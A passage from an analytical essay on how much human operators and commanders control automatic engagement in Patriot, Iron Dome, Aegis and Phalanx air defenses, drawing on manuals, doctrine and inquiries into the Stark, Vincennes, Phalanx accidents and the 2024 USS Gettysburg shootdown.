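Hawley calls the automatic mode "mostly an all-or-none operating mode", meaning that operators can let the system run or take over, but have few points at which they can influence its decisions while it is making them.

The 1987 manual seems to contradict Hawley, because it describes many adjustments. Crews can change the identification scores, the weapons control status and the list of places to defend, and they can make the system reserve some missiles for more important targets. They can also set an operator override time of 0 to 30 seconds, which is how long a target must stay in the queue before the system may fire on it. The override time looks like the kind of influence he wanted.

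The override time helps least against ballistic missiles, where automatic mode is most useful. A ballistic missile falling at 1,500 metres per second covers 45 km in 30 seconds. The battery can't wait that long, so the crew would have to set the override time close to zero. An aircraft flying at 250 metres per second covers only 7.5 km in 30 seconds. The battery can often wait that long, but the crew then usually has time to use semi-automatic mode anyway. Both speeds are illustrative.

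Most of the other settings take effect before the tracks appear. During the engagement, the operators can relabel a track, put a single target on hold or switch the whole battery to weapons hold. In an emergency they can shut down the radar, which also destroys any Patriot missiles in flight. These controls mostly permit or forbid fire, and the operators have to notice a problem before they can use them to correct it.

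Under weapons tight, the system fires by itself on tracks labeled hostile and leaves those labeled unknown to the crew. But the label doesn't show how close the classification was, so the system treats a track that barely met the threshold for hostile the same as one that scored far above it.

The treatment of hills is a good example of what Hawley meant. If a target seems likely to fly behind a hill before the missile can reach it, the system puts the letter M beside it in the queue. The radar would then lose the target, so the U.S. Army advised operators to use their judgment and delay the shot. In automatic mode, however, the system displays the warning but still fires on schedule unless an operator steps in, even though its designers had identified the situation as one that called for human judgment.

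Hawley's criticism is therefore fair for fast targets but somewhat too strong for aircraft when applied to the 1987 equipment. He may also have had later versions in mind, whose settings are not public.

### Iron Dome: which rockets to ignore

Iron Dome, which the Israeli company Rafael developed and Israel has used since 2011, first predicts where an incoming object will land, something Patriot's crew does not have to do for an aircraft. Most of the rockets it faces are unguided. Once the motor burns out, gravity and air resistance determine the rest of the flight, so a computer can work out the point of impact from a few seconds of radar measurements. If the rocket will land in open ground, the system does not fire at it. If it is heading for an area that the military has marked for protection, the computer selects a launcher and calculates where an interceptor can meet the rocket.

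People decide beforehand which areas to protect, and the machine applies this decision to each rocket. The prediction is never exact, so they must also decide how much margin to allow. Without air resistance, a rocket fired at 45 degrees travels a distance of

R = v² / g

where v is its speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Because the distance depends on the square of the speed, a 1% error in the measured speed shifts the predicted impact by about 2%. For a rocket with a range of 20 km, this is 400 metres.

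Suppose the protected area is a round town with a radius of 2 km, and the military adds a 400-metre safety margin around it. The area where a predicted impact triggers an interception grows from 12.6 to 18.1 square kilometres, or 44%. If rockets fall evenly over the region, the battery will engage 44% more of them, and most of the extra ones would have landed in fields.

### A salvo of 100 rockets

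Now suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 such rockets arrive together and the battery has 60 interceptors loaded. The system predicts that 30 will land in the town and 70 outside it. With two interceptors for each dangerous rocket, the battery uses all 60. Without the prediction, it would need 200 to fire at all 100 rockets.

If each interceptor has an 80% chance of success, independently of the others, firing one at each of the 30 rockets lets six through on average, and firing two at each lets through about one. With the 400-metre margin, the battery has to engage about 43 rockets instead of 30, and firing two interceptors at each would take 86, more than it has. Somebody has to decide in advance whether to narrow the margin or fire only one interceptor at some of the rockets, because there will be no time to discuss this during the attack.

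The flight lasts about 64 seconds. If the radar needs 10 seconds to establish the tracks and the interceptors have to leave 25 seconds before impact, the operator has 29 seconds to decide. If each decision takes three seconds, the operator can approve nine launches, and the other 21 dangerous rockets get no interceptor. If the system fires unless the operator objects, it launches interceptors at all 30 rockets, but the operator still has time to review only nine. Approving the whole salvo at once would be quicker, but the operator would not examine the rockets any more carefully.

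In all these arrangements, the machine filters out the 70 rockets without human input. If it is wrong about one of them, the rocket lands in the town and the operator never gets a launch to approve or refuse, much as an Aegis drop-track rule can hide a real aircraft from the crew.

### What the operator approves

Public accounts conflict on whether Iron Dome can fire without approval. In 2012 Human Rights Watch, which was campaigning against autonomous weapons, wrote that the system sends the operator a recommendation and the operator must immediately decide whether to give the order to fire, which is semi-automatic engagement. Other descriptions include a mode in which the system launches by itself while the crew watches and can cancel. Iron Dome has no public manual like the Army's for Patriot that would settle the question. Manufacturers have reason to emphasize speed, while an army criticized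 over autonomous weapons has reason to emphasize human control.

Both accounts could be true. The crew might be able to select either mode, as a Patriot crew can. Or the operator might approve a whole salvo or a period of firing, which one person would call human approval and another would call automatic fire. Given the times in the example, it is hard to believe that operators seriously consider each launch in a large salvo, whatever the mode is called, though they easily could with one or two rockets.

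The Hamas attack of October 7, 2023 is the obvious test of how much operators decide, since it began with thousands of rockets in a few hours, but the day's total is weak evidence of which mode the batteries were in. Three thousand rockets spread evenly over four hours would be about one every five seconds, which several batteries could share without much difficulty even if operators approved every launch. If the same number came in a few dense bursts, operators could not approve every launch. An official account would have to give the timing of the salvos and the setting of each battery to show how much the operators were deciding, and a military at war has good reason to keep these details secret.

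### Machine-gun fire, March 2018

On March 25, 2018, Iron Dome batteries near the Gaza Strip launched a volley of interceptors although nobody had fired a rocket. The Israeli military traced the launches to machine-gun fire from Gaza, where Hamas was holding an exercise. It attributed the mistake to the system's sensitivity.

Sensitivity here means how much evidence the system needs before it treats a radar return as a rocket. A lower threshold catches more small or briefly visible rockets and leaves more time to react, but the system also mistakes more objects for rockets. The best setting depends on the expected threat. In a tense week, a commander may reasonably accept some wasted interceptors, at a reported cost of tens of thousands of dollars each, to avoid missing a rocket aimed at a town.

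Sensitivity is therefore an operating choice, like the engagement mode, although a scale of autonomy would not include it. In automatic mode, lowering the threshold has the same effect as loosening an Aegis doctrine statement.

The incident doesn't show whether an operator approved the launches. If the system fired by itself, it mistook bullets for rockets and nobody corrected it in time. If an operator approved them, the screen probably showed a rocket heading for a protected area, and with a few seconds and no other source of information, the operator would have had little reason to refuse. Requiring approval protects against a mistaken track only when the person can get information that the computer doesn't have.

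## Rules and orders: who may change the mode

The operator who presses the button to approve a launch may not have the authority to approve it. Every shot from an air defense system involves three powers. The crew at the consoles sets the mode, their commanders usually decide which modes the crew may use, and permission to shoot may come from an officer of another service hundreds of kilometres away.

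A commander who permits automatic engagement also permits in advance every launch that meets the mode's criteria, unless another order blocks it. In semi-automatic engagement, someone still has to order each launch.

Manuals and course material explain who should hold each power. They are weaker evidence of who holds it on a given day, because armed forces rarely publish a particular ship's orders or a particular theater's rules of engagement.

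### Captains and watch teams

The captain of a US warship writes battle orders, which are standing instructions to the watch on how to fight the ship. *Battle Orders*, an undated slide from a course at the Navy's Surface Warfare Officers School, lists "equipment mode selection" among their minimum contents. It also prompts captains to decide how much latitude to give the tactical action officer to release weapons. These are separate decisions in the same document. A captain could let the tactical action officer fire at any hostile missile but forbid Auto-Special statements, or allow Auto-Special against sea-skimming missiles but require a call to the captain's cabin before anyone fires at an aircraft.

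Suppose a captain's orders allow the crew to activate an Auto-Special statement whenever intelligence warns of a missile attack. Weeks later, a warning arrives while the captain is asleep. The tactical action officer judges it credible and tells the combat systems coordinator to activate the statement at the console, and someone turns the launch key. If a missile then meets the statement's conditions, the ship fires. Without the statement, the tactical action officer would have to decide whether to engage that missile, and a supervisor would have to press the fire button.

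*Ship Systems Configuration*, from the same course, recommends that captains tie their weapons' settings to the Navy's weapons postures, called three, two and one. It adds a setting, "tactical", for heightened readiness. One order can then change the modes of several weapons together. According to the slide's notes, some ships use threat warnings or other tables instead, so a sailor who transfers between ships could hear a familiar term and expect the wrong settings. The scheme leaves out some sensors, for which the course recommends a separate battle order.

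*Fighting Notebook* lists what a crew should keep with the battle orders, including a summary of the rules of engagement, timelines for the expected threats and a checklist for reconfiguring the combat system. A crew that needs a checklist to change its settings can't count on finishing it after a sea-skimming missile appears over the horizon. The posture the captain chooses before an attack may therefore matter more than who has the right to change it during the attack.

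*Battle Orders*, a companion slide from the school (SWOS), describes who reviews these orders. The school does the most thorough early review, and trainers later use a checklist to confirm that the orders exist and that the crew follows them. The battle group commander may read them but has not always done so. The slide leaves the closest review to the ship's own senior officers and watch teams. Two ships in one group could therefore have different rules for automatic fire without the group commander knowing.

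### The strike group's air defense commander

A carrier and its escorts have an air defense commander, usually the captain of a cruiser, who directs air defense for the whole group. The post is part of the composite warfare commander concept, which puts a senior officer in charge of each area of warfare, such as air defense or the hunt for submarines. The U.S. Naval Institute's *CWC Revisited* (1986) credits the concept to Captain Stuart Landersman, who wanted experienced officers in these posts, and attributes most of the concept's reputed faults to how fleets applied it in exercises.

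Under what naval officers call command by negation, the air defense commander generally acts without asking permission, and the admiral intervenes only to forbid an action. The admiral supervises the commander much as an operator supervises a system in automatic mode, and has the same difficulty noticing a mistake in time.

The air defense commander can assign targets to ships and tell them when they may fire, but each ship's crew operates its own consoles. If the commander orders the group to hold fire unless told otherwise, every crew with an active Auto-Special statement has to deactivate it or turn its launch key off, because the setting would otherwise contradict the order.

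### From a Patriot battery to the area air defense commander

In a Patriot battery, a tactical control officer and an enlisted assistant operate the engagement control station. At battalion level, a tactical director and an assistant supervise the batteries. In 1987, the U.S. Army left the choice of mode to each unit's standing procedure, so the operators set the mode chosen by the officers who approved that procedure.

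The battery's switch also limited the battalion, which could fire a battery's missiles automatically only if the battery was in automatic mode and under centralized control, meaning that a higher headquarters authorizes its shots. If the battery was in semi-automatic mode, the battalion's order appeared as an alert on the battery assistant's console, and the assistant had to acknowledge it and press the engage button. This gave someone at the battery a chance to notice a mistake. In automatic mode, the battery's computer could carry out the order without anyone there touching a control.

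Above the battalion, permission to shoot comes from outside the Army's chain of command. The Army's field manual FM 3-01 (U.S. Army, 2020) separates command of air defense units from control of their fire. Army officers always command the units, but the area air defense commander controls their fire because the missiles fly through airspace that all the services share. This commander usually also leads the joint force's air operations and is typically an Air Force general. Engagement authority starts with the joint force commander, who can delegate it to the area air defense commander and, through regional and sector commanders, further down. The Army calls this line of commanders the kill chain, a term Navy officers use for the steps of an engagement.

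An Army fire control officer sits with whoever holds engagement authority and passes orders to the batteries. The officer may work in an air operations center, on a radar aircraft or on an Aegis ship. In peacetime and war, Patriot commanders are responsible for protecting an airfield or a port and can't delegate that responsibility, but they may fire only within rules that someone else sets. The Army concedes that this separation of responsibility from authority "can appear problematic" and says that unity of effort overcomes it, though unity of effort is more a goal than a procedure.

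Asking permission also takes time. Suppose, using invented figures, that the battalion, the fire control officer and the commander who decides each take ten seconds to handle a request, and that the answer takes another ten seconds to come back. In those 40 seconds, an aircraft flying at 250 metres per second covers 10 km, and a ballistic missile falling at 1,500 metres per second covers 60 km. A rule that requires permission may therefore be tolerable for aircraft but useless for missiles.

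The Army delegates shots by Avenger, a truck that carries small anti-aircraft missiles, and by the guns that protect bases from rockets and mortar shells to the lowest level that the rules allow. These are its shortest-range weapons, and their engagements can't wait for a request to travel up the chain and back. Orders to fire Patriot at aircraft, by contrast, typically come from the engagement authority by voice or data link. Under the same manual, commanders must delegate engagement authorization to the lowest level possible, so the Patriot practice reflects a judgment that the lowest possible level for aircraft is still fairly high.

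### Who permits automatic mode now

Newer doctrine gives clearer rules for firing than for changing modes. In 2020 the U.S. Army sorted its air defense rules of engagement into six categories, including one called "modes of control". Despite its name, this category concerns the relationship between a unit and its headquarters, not the choice between automatic and semi-automatic engagement.

Alert states come closer to covering the engagement mode. They prescribe how many people must be on duty, how the crew should configure its equipment, and how ready the crew must be to fire. The senior air defense artillery commander sets them in coordination with the area air defense commander and the regional or sector commander. Permission for the mode therefore seems to come mainly from Army officers, although the 2020 manual is less explicit about this than the 1987 one.

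The joint chain still restricts the mode indirectly. If the area air defense commander insists on approving each shot at an aircraft, a battery has to use semi-automatic mode against aircraft or block automatic launches at them in some other way, whatever its own procedure allows.

Under the 2020 rules, the level of control, which sets the lowest commander who may authorize a shot, can differ for ballistic missiles, drones, airplanes and helicopters. A battery might be allowed to fire on ballistic missiles by itself but need a sector commander's approval for every airplane. This would fit the separate automatic setting for missiles that some batteries seem to have had in 2003. Whether anyone outside the battery has to approve a shot would then depend on how the computer classifies the track.

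### Weapons control status

A weapons control status is an order from the area air defense commander, or a subordinate with delegated authority, that applies to a stated area for a stated time. It may be limited to certain weapons or types of aircraft. On the 1987 Patriot, it was also a setting, with separate switches for hold, tight and free. One status was always in effect, and the default was weapons tight.

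The table combines the 1987 settings with the U.S. Army's 2020 definitions of the three orders. The last two columns assume that launchers are ready and that nobody at the console does anything.

| Status | What the order allows a crew to fire at | Semi-automatic mode | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | Targets in self-defense, or targets that higher authority orders it to engage | No launch | No launch |
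| Tight | Hostile targets | No launch | The system fires on hostile tracks |
| Free | Any target without a positive identification as friendly | No launch | The system fires on hostile and unknown tracks |

Suppose two hostile tracks, three unknown tracks and one friendly track are within reach of a battery that has enough missiles. In automatic mode, the system fires on none of them under hold, two under tight and five under free. In semi-automatic mode, it fires on none under any status until an operator acts. Changing the status from hold to free therefore allows a battery in automatic mode to fire on three unidentified aircraft without anyone moving its engagement switch.

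Someone outside the battery can make that change. In 1987, battalion operators could change the status of one battery or all of them from their own consoles, and the batteries' computers accepted the change automatically. In this respect, the battalion had more control over how freely an automatic battery fired than over the battery's mode switch.

The order and the software also differ under weapons hold. The 1987 software let an operator fire manually on a hostile track in a hold area. The order, as the Army now defines it, permits this only in self-defense or on instruction from higher command, so the console could allow a shot that the operator had no permission to take. The software was stricter than the order in another case. It never fired automatically on an "assumed friend", although that label may not amount to the positive identification that protects an aircraft under weapons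 free.

Commanders can also intervene in single engagements. The 2020 manual's fire control orders include three that stop a shot in different ways:

- Engage hold stops the system from firing automatically on one target. Missiles already in flight continue.
- Cease fire stops the firing sequence against a target, usually because another unit is engaging it. Missiles already in flight continue here too.
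- Hold fire is an emergency order. The crew must stop firing and, if the equipment allows it, keep missiles already in flight from reaching the target.

"Hold fire" is the only order that withdraws permission to engage after launch. If an officer learns after launch that the target is friendly and orders "cease fire", the missile will keep flying. The terms "hold fire", "engage hold" and "weapons hold" are similar enough to confuse a crew under pressure.

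### Self-defense

Self-defense lets a unit fire without permission from above. The U.S. Army's 2020 manual requires commanders at all levels to do whatever is necessary to protect their forces and equipment from air or missile attack, and treats self-defense as part of every rule of engagement. A battery commander without engagement authority may therefore still fire on a missile heading for the battery. The wording covers the commander's own forces and equipment, so it is less clear whether a battery could invoke self-defense for a nearby city it is there to protect.

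On the 1987 equipment, the computer would not fire by itself under weapons hold, so a person had to exercise this right. The console gave the operators a self-defense alert when a target threatened the battery, if someone had entered the battery as a place to defend. The accuracy of the alert depended on the accuracy of the track. Hawley writes that the 2003 shootdown of a British Tornado was a permissible self-defense engagement, because Patriot had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. A crew firing in self-defense does not need to ask a higher headquarters, so no one there has a chance to recognize the aircraft.

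A crew that is allowed to fire still can't if its system is in the wrong setting. In Montgomery's South China Sea story, the crew is allowed to defend itself, but its launch key is off.

### Two meanings of "autonomous"

In writing about weapons, "autonomous" usually describes what a machine does without a person, as in Pentagon Directive 3000.09, but in air defense doctrine it can describe a unit that has lost contact with its headquarters.

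The U.S. Army's 2020 manual describes three modes of control. Under centralized control, a higher headquarters must authorize each engagement. Under decentralized control, the higher headquarters monitors its units and intervenes only when necessary, for example to stop two batteries from firing at the same target. Autonomous operation begins when a firing unit loses all communications with higher tactical headquarters, including voice, data link and chat. The unit's commander then takes full responsibility for its fire, within the existing rules of engagement, weapons control status and earlier instructions.

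These modes roughly match the idea of a human in, on or out of the loop, except that the human is at headquarters. They don't specify what the battery's own operators do. An "autonomous" Patriot battery may be in semi-automatic mode, with its crew deciding on every launch. A battery under centralized control may be in automatic mode, with its computer carrying out a distant officer's orders while its crew watches. Most schemes for ranking autonomous weapons would rate the centrally controlled battery as more autonomous.

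The definition of autonomous operation also excludes a battery whose data link fails but whose radio still works, because headquarters can still give it orders. In 1987, Patriot batteries that had lost contact with their battalion could exchange tracks and engagement decisions with each other. No superior would be able to stop such batteries, but they would still have other crews' information.

Losing contact can change what an automatic mode does in practice. If a battery is in automatic mode under weapons free when the links fail, its last orders still allow it to fire on unknown tracks, and no headquarters can tell it that a friendly aircraft is returning without a working transponder. If the last status was hold, the battery is limited to self-defense and targets that higher authority has already ordered it to engage. A report that a battery "operated autonomously" is hard to interpret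 without both the engagement mode and the last weapons control status.

### Limits on Patriot since 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down the Tornado and then a US Navy F-18. The F-18 was shot down after an order to bring launchers to ready. Hawley reports that the Air Force then withdrew all engagement authority from Patriot units, even in self-defense. A battery could fire only if the Air Force's controlling authority approved the specific shot. The withdrawal did not change the engagement switch, so a battery could be in automatic mode without permission to fire.

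Hawley thinks the rule "took Patriot out of the fight", because a ballistic missile often leaves too little time for such a request. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles during the invasion, so it is unknown how much the rule would have hindered Patriot's defense against one. Patriot units launched nothing further, so the absence of new friendly fire is weak evidence that the rule worked. Hawley also writes that the Army later added more oversight of engagement decisions to Patriot's chain of command.

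In January 2017 Hawley wrote that similar restrictions still applied and that the Air Force retained engagement authority for any Patriot shot. The Army's 2020 manual supports this for aircraft, where it describes orders from the engagement authority as the typical way to control Patriot's fire. But it also treats self-defense as a right under all rules of engagement and allows commanders to delegate authority over ballistic missile engagements to units as small as a battery, so it does not support the claim for every shot. The Army also expected a new command network, IBCS, to improve how its brigades and theater-level air defense commands control engagements, and wrote that their commanders may receive engagement authority.

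The strict rule of 2003 thus appears to have softened, at least in doctrine, while higher command still controls fire against aircraft. The manual describes what commanders may do, but a theater's rules of engagement can be stricter. It is uncertain whether a US battery on duty in 2026 must ask permission before firing on a ballistic missile, and the answer may differ between regions.

These limits apply to US units. Other countries that operate Patriot have their own chains of authority, so an ally's battery may have the same switches but different people entitled to use them. Israeli practice is harder to trace without a public manual showing who may change Iron Dome's mode. Someone in the Israeli military has to choose the protected areas, the sensitivity and any automatic setting before a salvo arrives. Officers far above the operator may make those choices, in which case the operator's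 approval of a launch would be a small part of the decision.

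## Inquiries into naval incidents, 1987 to 2024

US military investigations can show how a crew had set its weapons at a particular minute. Two of them are detailed enough for a reader to follow the incident minute by minute. Both incidents happened in the Persian Gulf, less than fourteen months apart. One crew failed to shoot at an attacker, and another later shot down an airliner.

### USS Stark, May 1987

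On the evening of May 17, 1987, an Iraqi Mirage fighter fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the frigate USS Stark, which was patrolling the central Gulf. Both hit, killing 37 sailors. The ship's Phalanx gun, which was meant to stop such missiles, did not fire.

Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the formal investigation. The U.S. Navy (2018) later released his report to a private requester with large parts blacked out. Sharp found that Phalanx was in "stand-by" throughout the attack, not in manual or automatic mode. Two members of the watch could have switched it to manual, but neither did.

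The captain, Glenn Brindel, gave a different account at first. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning*, he said he had kept the gun in manual and had no time to switch it to automatic. Unnamed officials told the newspaper that the gun should have sounded an alarm even in manual mode. Sharp's finding would explain why no alarm sounded if the gun does not search for targets on standby. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*, a chronology, gives a third version, in which the crew put the gun on standby at about 2108, a minute before the first missile struck. Sharp's version deserves the most weight because he had the crew's testimony and technical evidence on the gun, but the released text doesn't show who chose standby or when.

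In the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*, Brindel explained that he avoided automatic mode because the gun might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile. This was a reasonable peacetime policy for a gun that reportedly sends no IFF query. But manual mode works only if someone is at the console, and Stark's operator had left for the toilet at about 2050 with the permission of the senior technician on watch. Nobody told the tactical action officer, and the operator was still away when the missiles hit.

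The crew had plenty of warning about the Mirage. A US radar aircraft was tracking it, and USS Coontz repeatedly reported by radio that its flight profile matched an attack on shipping. At about 2102 a radar operator told the tactical action officer that the aircraft would pass within four nautical miles of Stark. A minute later the operator asked permission to warn the pilot, and the officer told him to wait. The Mirage turned towards the ship at about 2105, but nobody in the combat information center noticed until about 2107, when the pilot was launching his first missile.

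In the two minutes that remained, the watch team tried to find the captain, radioed the Mirage twice, and sent a sailor on deck to arm the decoy launchers, which took 45 seconds. An officer who went to operate the weapons control console had to ask the ship's second-in-command to get out of the seat. A lookout saw a missile coming, but his report did not reach the tactical action officer. Automatic mode on Phalanx would have left the team with one less task, because the captain would have made the firing decision hours earlier.

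Even in the right mode, the Phalanx gun might not have saved the ship. The missiles came from about 30 degrees to the left of the bow, while the gun on this class of frigate stands at the stern, behind the superstructure. Sharp found that the ship never turned to give its weapons a clear line of fire. The gun had also been intermittently failing one of its tests because of a badly connected wire. Brindel knew of the fault but did not report it, partly because an officer had told him that the gun would work in an override setting called Battle Short. The crew had not fired the gun since March 22, and some wrongly believed that they could practice only in approved gunnery areas. Phalanx needed the right mode, a clear line of fire and sound wiring to defend Stark, and the crew had checked none of these that evening.

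The officers also disagreed about the readiness condition of the whole ship. Brindel believed it was III Yellow, while the tactical action officer and two others on watch believed it was III White. In the usual US color code, white means an attack is unlikely and yellow means it is probable. If the captain's orders had tied weapon modes to readiness conditions, as the Surface Warfare Officers School recommends, this misunderstanding could have left several weapons in the wrong mode at once.

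The Navy blacked out Sharp's opinions in the released text, but the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* reported that he blamed serious deficiencies in command and judged that the combat system could have defended the ship if the crew had used it properly. In a letter described in the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Skipper Blames Faulty Radar*, Brindel conceded that the watch had made mistakes but argued that the ship's radars and electronics had not worked as advertised. Sharp's findings partly support him, since the equipment that should have detected and tracked aircraft automatically was out of order, but Brindel had not reported that fault either. The Navy reprimanded him and the tactical action officer, and both left the service.

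### USS Vincennes, July 1988

After the attack on Stark, US commanders in the Gulf received revised rules of engagement, which emphasized that they did not have to wait to be shot at before responding. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, made this point in his endorsement of the next major inquiry, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

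On July 3, 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its officers believed the aircraft was an F-14 fighter coming to join the attack. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, had the ship's data tapes, which held the position, height, speed and IFF replies of every track, second by second, and most of the buttons that operators had pressed. He could therefore compare the system's records with what the crew had told each other.

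| Time (UTC) | What Aegis recorded | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 0647 | A new track at 47 nautical miles, just after takeoff | Treated it as unidentified and assumed it was hostile |
| 0650 | Only a civilian IFF code in reply to the system's queries | Announced an F-14 after one console briefly showed a military code |
| 0651 | Range 28 miles and closing | The captain told his superiors he would fire at 20 miles unless it turned away |
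| 0652 | Range 20 miles, climbing through 10,000 feet | The captain held fire, and the ship kept sending warnings |
| 0653 | Range 15 to 16 miles, still climbing | A sailor began to report that it was descending |
| 0654 | Climbing through 13,000 feet | The captain turned the firing key, and the ship launched two missiles |

The F-14 label probably came from a console that an operator used to query aircraft by hand. The operator had aimed it at the area around Bandar Abbas, a joint military and civilian airfield, and its aim did not follow the airliner as it flew away. The console seems to have picked up a military aircraft there, perhaps one on the ground. It showed a code that intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s. Aegis, in its own queries to the airliner, received only the civilian code.

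The report of a descent is harder to explain. A petty officer called out that the aircraft was losing 1,000 feet per mile and gaining speed. If it had been at 11,000 feet when 12 miles away, that rate would have put it at about 8,000 feet by nine miles, when the radar showed it above 13,000. The petty officer's console would have shown it climbing, and so would the console of the officer who advised the captain on air threats, but that officer passed on the report without checking the display. The captain, Will Rogers, was watching the gunboats on large screens that could not show an aircraft's current altitude.

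Two Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which a person under stress who expects an attack perceives evidence that fits the expectation. This is nearly the opposite of automation bias, because the system's data were correct and the crew believed each other instead. Another explanation comes from a retelling reposted in Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History*, in which Rogers asked about the aircraft by its old track number, which the system had since given to a US Navy jet that really was descending. If so, the system's handling of track numbers contributed to the error. But the source is weak, and General George Crist, who headed the US command in the region, describes the petty officer volunteering the reports over the ship's internal circuit rather than answering a question.

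The senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much the false descent mattered. Crist thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it unlikely to have been decisive, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles could still have attacked. Crist issued a letter of censure to the air warfare adviser, and the secretary of defense withdrew it on Crowe's recommendation. Crowe held Iran principally responsible, found no culpable conduct aboard the ship and concluded that Aegis had performed as designed. While the report was still under review, Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* summed up the leaked findings in its title. Crowe nevertheless asked the Navy to redesign the displays, in particular to show on the large screens whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

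### Would another mode have saved the airliner?

The modes in use are only partly public. One of the ship's two Phalanx guns was broken, and the other was in automatic mode but could not fire because its "hold fire" control was on. For the missiles, Fogarty's team checked which Aegis doctrine statements were active, but the section headed "Combat Systems Doctrine" is blank in the public version. The timeline does show that a person was in the loop for this launch, since the captain made the decision and turned the key.

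An Auto-Special statement written for sea-skimming missiles would not have matched an airliner at 13,500 feet and 383 knots. It would have made no difference, because Rogers could still have ordered the launch himself. If the crew had instead written a statement to engage any hostile track within 20 miles, and had entered the airliner as hostile, the system would have fired at about 0652, when Rogers chose to wait, and the passengers would have died sooner.

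The better case for automation is that it might have helped indirectly, by letting Rogers wait. He fired when he did partly because the supposed F-14 was about to come too close for his missiles to engage it well. If he had trusted an automatic mode to stop any missile the aircraft launched, he might have let it come closer and seen it fly past. Waiting would have been a considerable gamble. He had one working Phalanx, was maneuvering hard in a gun battle and was operating under rules written so that no US ship would again take the first hit.

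Automatic identification might have helped more. Aegis received the correct civilian code each time it queried the airliner, and a rule could have labeled any aircraft that sent that code while climbing in the airway as probably civilian. But the officers had reason to distrust such a label, because Iranian military aircraft used civilian codes and sometimes flew along civilian routes, and air routes covered at least half of the Gulf's navigable waters. Crowe thought the crew would have kept treating the aircraft as possibly hostile even without the F-14 report. The only setting certain to prevent the launch was the firing key's off position, and the captain turned the key on because he believed he was under attack.

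The case also complicates the claim that ordinary aircraft leave people time to think. Seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first detection and the decision, a long time in missile defense. But Rogers learned of the possible threat only about four minutes before he decided, and Crist estimated that he effectively had less than a minute to decide. The rest of the time was lost to the gunboats and the crowded voice circuits.

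### Three Phalanx accidents

Phalanx was involved in three well-known accidents between 1989 and 1996. The widely available accounts are short and mostly secondhand, so their details, especially about the operating mode, are less certain than those of the two Gulf inquiries.

During an exercise in October 1989, USS El Paso fired its Phalanx at a target drone. The gun hit the drone and then fired at it again as it fell towards the sea. Some rounds struck the bridge of USS Iwo Jima, killing an officer and wounding another sailor. A falling wreck could apparently still meet the gun's criteria for a target, and the gun had no way to take account of a ship behind the wreck.

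In February 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraq fired anti-ship missiles towards a group of ships that included the battleship USS Missouri. Missouri launched chaff, clouds of metal strips that draw missiles away from a ship. The Phalanx on the nearby frigate USS Jarrett was in automatic mode and fired at the chaff, and several rounds hit Missouri. The mode mattered because an operator in manual mode would have had to choose the chaff as a target.

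In the third accident, a person did give the order to fire. In June 1996, a US Navy A-6 was towing a target for the Japanese destroyer Yugiri during an exercise in the Pacific when the ship's Phalanx locked on to the aircraft instead of the target and shot it down. Both crew members ejected and survived. Investigators reportedly concluded that an officer had ordered the gun to fire before the aircraft was out of range. The officer decided when to fire, but the gun's automatic tracking determined what it hit. A crew that controls only the moment of firing has to make sure beforehand that nothing else within range could be mistaken for a target.

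### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

In the early hours of December 22, 2024, local time, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy F/A-18 Super Hornets that were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. It shot down one of them. Ten months earlier, the German frigate Hessen had mistakenly fired at a US drone in the same waters. The Navy published its 152-page investigation of the Gettysburg incident on December 4, 2025, with names, accountability actions and many of the conclusions blacked out.

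Gettysburg was responsible for the air defense of the whole carrier group but had operated with it on only seven of the 45 days before the incident. According to investigators quoted in The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the cruiser had often lost Link 16, the data link through which ships and aircraft share their positions. Its IFF system sometimes showed out-of-date replies and sometimes failed to display those in Mode 5, the encrypted military mode. The sailors on watch that night did not know that the IFF system was not working.

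Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reconstructs the evening of December 21 in UTC, which was a few hours behind local time:

- At about 5 p.m. the carrier launched strikes against the Houthis in Yemen. Not every unit had received the plan for defending the group's aircraft, and the air defense commander had not fully approved it.
- From about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m. Link 16 was down.
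- The Houthis fired drones and cruise missiles at the group sooner than the Navy had expected. Commanders told some of the strike aircraft to help defend the ships, which surprised Gettysburg's captain, who called his superiors to object.
- As the aircraft came back, watchstanders on Gettysburg believed that all of them had already landed. The two Super Hornets appeared as "unknown" instead of friendly.
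- At 11:25 p.m. the cruiser fired an SM-2 missile at the first jet, which its crew had identified as a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile. Both aviators ejected before the missile struck.
- About a minute later it fired at the second jet. The pilot accelerated, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind.

Other sensors were also degraded. According to The War Zone, the crew had reduced the cruiser's main radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the engagements. The radar aircraft overhead also had problems.

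Someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain could have canceled the engagement or ordered the crew to hold fire, but did neither for almost five minutes. Under command by negation, that silence allowed the firing to continue. The two launches were only about a minute apart, so only an almost immediate order could have protected the second jet. The delay mainly endangered any aircraft still in the air. The War Zone also reports calls to cease fire that people ignored or did not hear, which is consistent with the captain's silence if the calls came from others.

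### The mode and the judgment on the captain

*Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), the Navy's own summary, does not name the engagement mode, and neither does any other public account, including the press articles that quote the full report. The investigators treat both shots as decisions by the captain, which suggests semi-automatic engagement. This is only an inference, because a captain who activates an Auto-Special statement also makes a decision, although "the decision to shoot" would be an unusual way to describe it.

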